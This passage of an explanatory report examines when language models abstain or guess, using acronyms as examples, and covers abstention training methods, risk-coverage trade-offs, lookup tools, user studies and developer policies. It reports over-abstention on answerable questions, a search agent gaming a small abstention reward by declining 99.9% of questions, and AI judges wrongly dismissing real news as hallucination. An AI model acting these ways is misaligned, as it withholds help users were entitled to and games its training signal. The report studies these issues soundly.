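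The transfer is far from complete, though. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on NQ questions with TruthRL's rewards, abstentions on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 2.1% to 28.1%, and correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share of correct answers by about 17 points instead of 11, so the model was better than chance at abstaining where it would have been wrong, but not very good at it.

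Abstain-R1 also abstained more often on unanswerable questions from two test sets it had not seen in training. The rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other. Nobody could answer those questions, so the result shows that the model learned to spot faulty questions, not gaps in its own knowledge.

A more direct test would use two models that know different facts. If each model learns its own limits, it should abstain when it doesn't know a fact, even if the other model does, and training it on the other model's labels should work less well than training it on its own. Kadavath and colleagues found only a small advantage of this kind when models predicted their own success, so abstention training may also mostly teach a model to recognize questions that are hard for any model.

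Acronyms would suit such a test because "What does PGGB stand for?" differs only in the acronym from a question the model can answer, so the model cannot use the question's form to decide when to abstain. None of the papers on these training methods reports separate results for acronyms, and all the models trained in them had 13 billion parameters or fewer. The high abstention rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 do not show whether their developers used labelled examples, a three-way reward or some other method.

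## What abstaining costs, and when looking things up is better

GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions. When researchers told it to guess, about a quarter of its right answers were to questions it had declined to answer before. Declining a question the model would have answered correctly is called over-abstention.

Abstaining lost little in this case, because guessing added almost ten wrong answers for each additional right one. It was therefore the better policy for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

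Abstaining can also suppress partial knowledge. A model may be able to identify PGGB as a tool for comparing genomes but not expand the acronym. If it replies only "I don't know", the user doesn't get the detail that would have made a web search easy.

A cautious model may go beyond abstaining and dismiss something real as invented. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes a case at Workloft, a company that filters AI news with a language model. The filter picked out a new Anthropic standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. A second AI agent flagged the item as a probable hallucination, partly because a detail about re-locking a quantum computer's laser sounded made up. Opening Anthropic's page showed that the standard was real. Earlier, a panel of AI judges at the same company had unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its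 dates fell after their training data ended. Telling the judges the current date stopped these mistakes.

This is one company's account of its own system, and it gives no error rate. But it shows why "I don't recognise PGGB" is an abstention, while "PGGB does not exist" is a factual claim that is still a guess if the model hasn't checked.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Answer or to Abstain* that models tend to know less about minority cultures and about subjects discussed mainly in less widely used languages. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore more often turn away people who ask about these subjects. The same probably applies to small technical fields, whose acronyms rarely appear in print.

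Finally, people who keep getting "I don't know" may switch to an assistant that always answers, and if that assistant makes things up, the first one's caution will not have protected them.

### The trade-off between answers and errors

A model that can rank its answers by confidence can raise the accuracy of the answers it gives by giving fewer of them. Suppose a model has a best guess for each of 100 acronyms, and we sort the guesses by confidence into five groups of 20. From the most confident group to the least, 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of the guesses are right. The table shows the results as the model answers more questions, starting with the most confident group. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer subtracts the penalty.

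| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right answers withheld | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 36 | 18 | 10 |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 13% | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 60 | 47 | 13 | 22% | 8 | 34 | −70 |
| 80 | 53 | 27 | 34% | 2 | 26 | −190 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 45% | 0 | 10 | −350 |

Plotting the fourth column against the first gives a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Answering 80 questions instead of 100 removes 18 wrong answers and only two right ones. Answering 20 instead of 40 removes four wrong answers and 16 right ones. As coverage falls, avoiding each further error loses more right answers.

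The shape of the curve depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, 45% of the answers would be wrong at any coverage, and abstaining would only make the model less useful. Teaching the model more facts lowers the risk at full coverage, while making its confidence a better guide to correctness lowers the risk when it answers only some of the questions.

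### How the stakes set the threshold

The best point on the curve depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which the curve does not show. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with a wrong elevator capacity limit, and add that overestimating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. A single penalty for wrong answers also ignores whether an answer is too high or too low. Telling people that an elevator holds 800 kg when its limit is 630 kg could lead them to overload it, while telling them 500 kg would only mean an extra trip.

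The stakes of the same question can also depend on who is asking. For example, the medical abbreviation "CA" can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. Suppose a model is 70% sure that it means cancer in one sentence. For a student reading a textbook, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, a penalty of 1. For a clinician about to treat a patient, the penalty might be 9. Suppose also that reading the rest of the document would make the model 95% sure, but that the time and effort would subtract 0.1 points.

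| Choice | Average score for the student | Average score for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "cancer" at once | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Read the document, then answer | 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

If the model can't look up the answer, it should answer the student but abstain for the clinician. Looking it up is best for both when possible, and it lets the model give the clinician an answer.

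Checking is not always worthwhile. If the model's answer had a 98% chance of being right, answering the student immediately would earn 0.96 points on average. Consulting a source that was always right would earn only 0.90 after the deduction for using it. With the clinician, an immediate answer would earn 0.80, so checking would still score higher. High stakes therefore justify looking up facts even when the model is very likely to be right.

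### Between a bare answer and "I don't know"

Besides answering or abstaining, a model that is uncertain about an acronym can ask for context, list possible meanings with the field each belongs to, offer a guess labelled as a guess, or give a partial answer. If it has a search tool, it can also look the acronym up.

The table applies these responses to a user who wants the name of the genomics tool but asks only "What does PGGB stand for?"

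| Response | If the model knows all three meanings | If it knows only the film guild | If it knows none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expansion, stated as fact | Right one time in three, if it picks at random | Wrong for this user | Almost certainly a fabrication |
| "Which field is it from?" | Right after the user replies | Must abstain after the user replies | Must abstain after the user replies |
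| "In film, it stands for ..." | Right, if it lists all three | True, and the user can see that it doesn't apply | Nothing to list |
| A labelled guess | Less useful than the list | Wrong, but the user has a warning | Almost certainly wrong, with a warning |
| A web search | Unnecessary if it lists all three | Probably finds the tool | Probably finds the tool |

Asking for context works well when the model can correctly expand the acronym for several fields. But the user's answer can also make a fabrication more convincing. If the tool never appeared in the model's training data and the user says they work in genomics, the model could replace "Perfect Guard Group Buy" with something like "Pan-Genome Gene Browser", which is much harder to recognise as false.

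Naming the field alongside each meaning also lets a model give a true answer without determining which meaning the user wants. For example, "In film, PGGB stands for Production Guild of Great Britain" is true whatever the user had in mind. The model doesn't need to determine whether its list of meanings is complete either, as long as it doesn't present the list as complete.

A guess labelled with a confidence level lets the user decide whether to rely on it, and the user usually has more information about the stakes than the model does. If the model gives "cancer" as the meaning of "CA" with 70% confidence, a student can accept the answer and a clinician can check it. This works only if the percentage is roughly accurate, which it often isn't for obscure facts.

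A partial answer gives less detail but is less likely to be wrong. A model that has read papers mentioning PGGB but cannot recall the full name can reasonably call it "a tool used in pangenome research". That description is more likely to be right than any particular expansion because it is compatible with many of them. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for abstaining, leaving out doubtful details or asking for clarification.

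### A dictionary for chip designers

A web search cannot help with acronyms used only inside one organisation. In *Ask-EDA*, Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for IBM's chip designers, who use many such terms. Five experts compiled a dictionary of 249 abbreviations, only about a quarter of which were common in the wider industry.

The assistant first searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question. It then checks the question and those passages for any string in the dictionary. When it finds one, it adds a sentence to the model's prompt, such as "RAT is usually short for Required Arrival Time", followed by a description if the dictionary has one. The model then writes its answer.

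The team tested this on 100 questions of the form "What does RAT stand for?", using two models with 13 billion parameters, IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama 2. They mainly measured recall, which is roughly how much of the correct expansion appears in the answer. Adding the dictionary raised recall by more than 70%. The comparison version already searched the company's documents, so document search alone had left many abbreviations unresolved. One likely reason is that engineers use abbreviations in documents without spelling them out.

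Neither model reached full recall, even though the researchers confirmed that the right entry was in the prompt each time. They blame the models' limitations, made worse by long, complicated prompts. Newer models are probably better at copying an answer from a prompt, but a developer who adds a dictionary should still check that the model uses it.

The test has two other weaknesses. All 100 abbreviations came from the dictionary, so the test doesn't show how the assistant handles one that isn't in it. Recall also isn't reduced by anything extra in the answer, so a model that gave the right expansion and then added a false one would get the same score.

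Exact matching can still supply the wrong meaning when an acronym is ambiguous. In computer security, for instance, RAT usually means remote access trojan. The word "usually" in the added sentence allows for other meanings, but a dictionary with one meaning per acronym could still steer the model towards the wrong one. Listing each meaning with its field would be safer.

### Search agents that can abstain

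Search does not remove the need to abstain. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 still had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search. Some facts, such as a private person's unlisted birthday, are not on the web. A model that searches therefore has to judge whether it has found enough to answer.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues studied how to train this judgement. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, a model that sends queries to a search tool, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 worked examples from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on another 5,000 questions.

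A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. In some versions, abstaining earned a fixed number of points. In the team's own method, AWA-RL, the reward for abstaining depended on the question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

Here p is how often the model got the question right before this stage of training, with a minimum of 5%, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

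Without that adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. With γ at 1, this means the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With γ at 0.2, the threshold falls to about 25%. With γ at 0, abstaining gets no reward, so any guess is worth making.

The table gives averages over three sets of questions. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

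| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Right, as a share of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 53.0 | 47.0 | 0 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuning only, 20% of examples abstain | 51.2 | 35.7 | 13.1 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 56.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0.2 for abstaining | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
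| Reinforcement learning, 0.8 for abstaining | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 74.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | 73.8 |

Adding 30% unanswerable questions barely changed how often the fine-tuned agent abstained. Without fine-tuning, the same addition made the agent abstain on 52% of questions and cut its correct answers to 30.5%.

A fixed reward for abstaining was even riskier without fine-tuning, when just 0.05 points led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Completing a search is much harder than writing a refusal, so an agent that has not yet learned to search can earn the small reward far more easily than the large one.

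The results also trace part of a real risk–coverage curve. Compared with giving no reward for abstaining, AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 led to 18 more abstentions and 2.3 fewer right answers per 100 questions, so about 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. Raising γ to 1 led to another 19 abstentions and a further drop of 7.1 right answers, so about 37% of the answers withheld at this step would have been right. These figures are rough because each setting used a separately trained model, and training also changes the answers.

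Zhang, Fan and colleagues consider 0.2 the best setting for γ, based on a score that combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of given answers that are right. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should prefer γ = 1, which has a net score of 30, compared with 25 for γ = 0.2.

AWA-RL's advantage is also smaller over a fixed reward than over a model that never abstains. With γ at 0.25, the AWA-RL model abstained about as often as the model trained with a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, and got 2.1 more questions right per 100. The study tested only one model, which has 7 billion parameters, and the collapse may be easier to prevent in larger models.

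### Facts that change

Current version numbers and prices are worth looking up even when a model is confident, because the value it learned may be out of date. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. On the 22 questions in its first report, the chatbots often gave reliable answers, but sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different rules.

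A signal of familiarity or confidence may not catch either kind of mistake, because the subject appears often in the training data and the model may give the same answer on every try. A developer could instruct the model to search whenever the answer is likely to have changed, even when its confidence is high.

### How people react to expressed doubt

Experiments suggest that it helps people when a model says it is unsure, but that the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

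People tend to trust models too much when the answers contain no sign of doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

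In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This is another reason to look an acronym up, since a link gives the user something to check. A link helps less when the source is real but does not support the claim, as often happened in HalluHard.

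Fewer studies cover outright abstention. *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of turning down a request. People found a brief refusal without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and they generally liked replies that redirected them to something the model could do. Only one of the two experiments is close to abstaining for lack of knowledge, because in the other the model declined requests as a matter of policy. Still, users would probably prefer "I don't know what PGGB stands for, but knowing which field it comes from would help me search" to "I don't know".

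None of these experiments followed people over months of ordinary use, so they cannot show how many would stop using an assistant that often abstained, or whether fewer false answers would eventually bring them back.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. The first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

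Neither ranking is enough to decide whether to guess. Both fit a penalty of 0.01 for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile above about 1% confidence, and a penalty of 1,000, which raises that threshold to about 99.9%. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Stating "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as fact would violate that value, but abstaining or labelling it as a guess could satisfy it.

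OpenAI is unlikely to now prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Other parts of the revision apply more directly to ambiguous acronyms. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants a model to cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and to ask for clarification as needed. A new subsection is about how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a user means. A model that remembered a user's earlier questions about genomes could use them to choose between the meanings of PGGB without asking.

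Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, but also treats unhelpful caution as a real drawback. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Both approaches lead to much the same behaviour when an acronym is unfamiliar, though, because under either one the model should not invent an expansion or hide what it does know.

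A developer's models may not behave as its published policy describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec in March, before the revision. A test of abstention would need more than the ranking, because someone has to decide how many right answers a model may withhold to avoid one fabrication.
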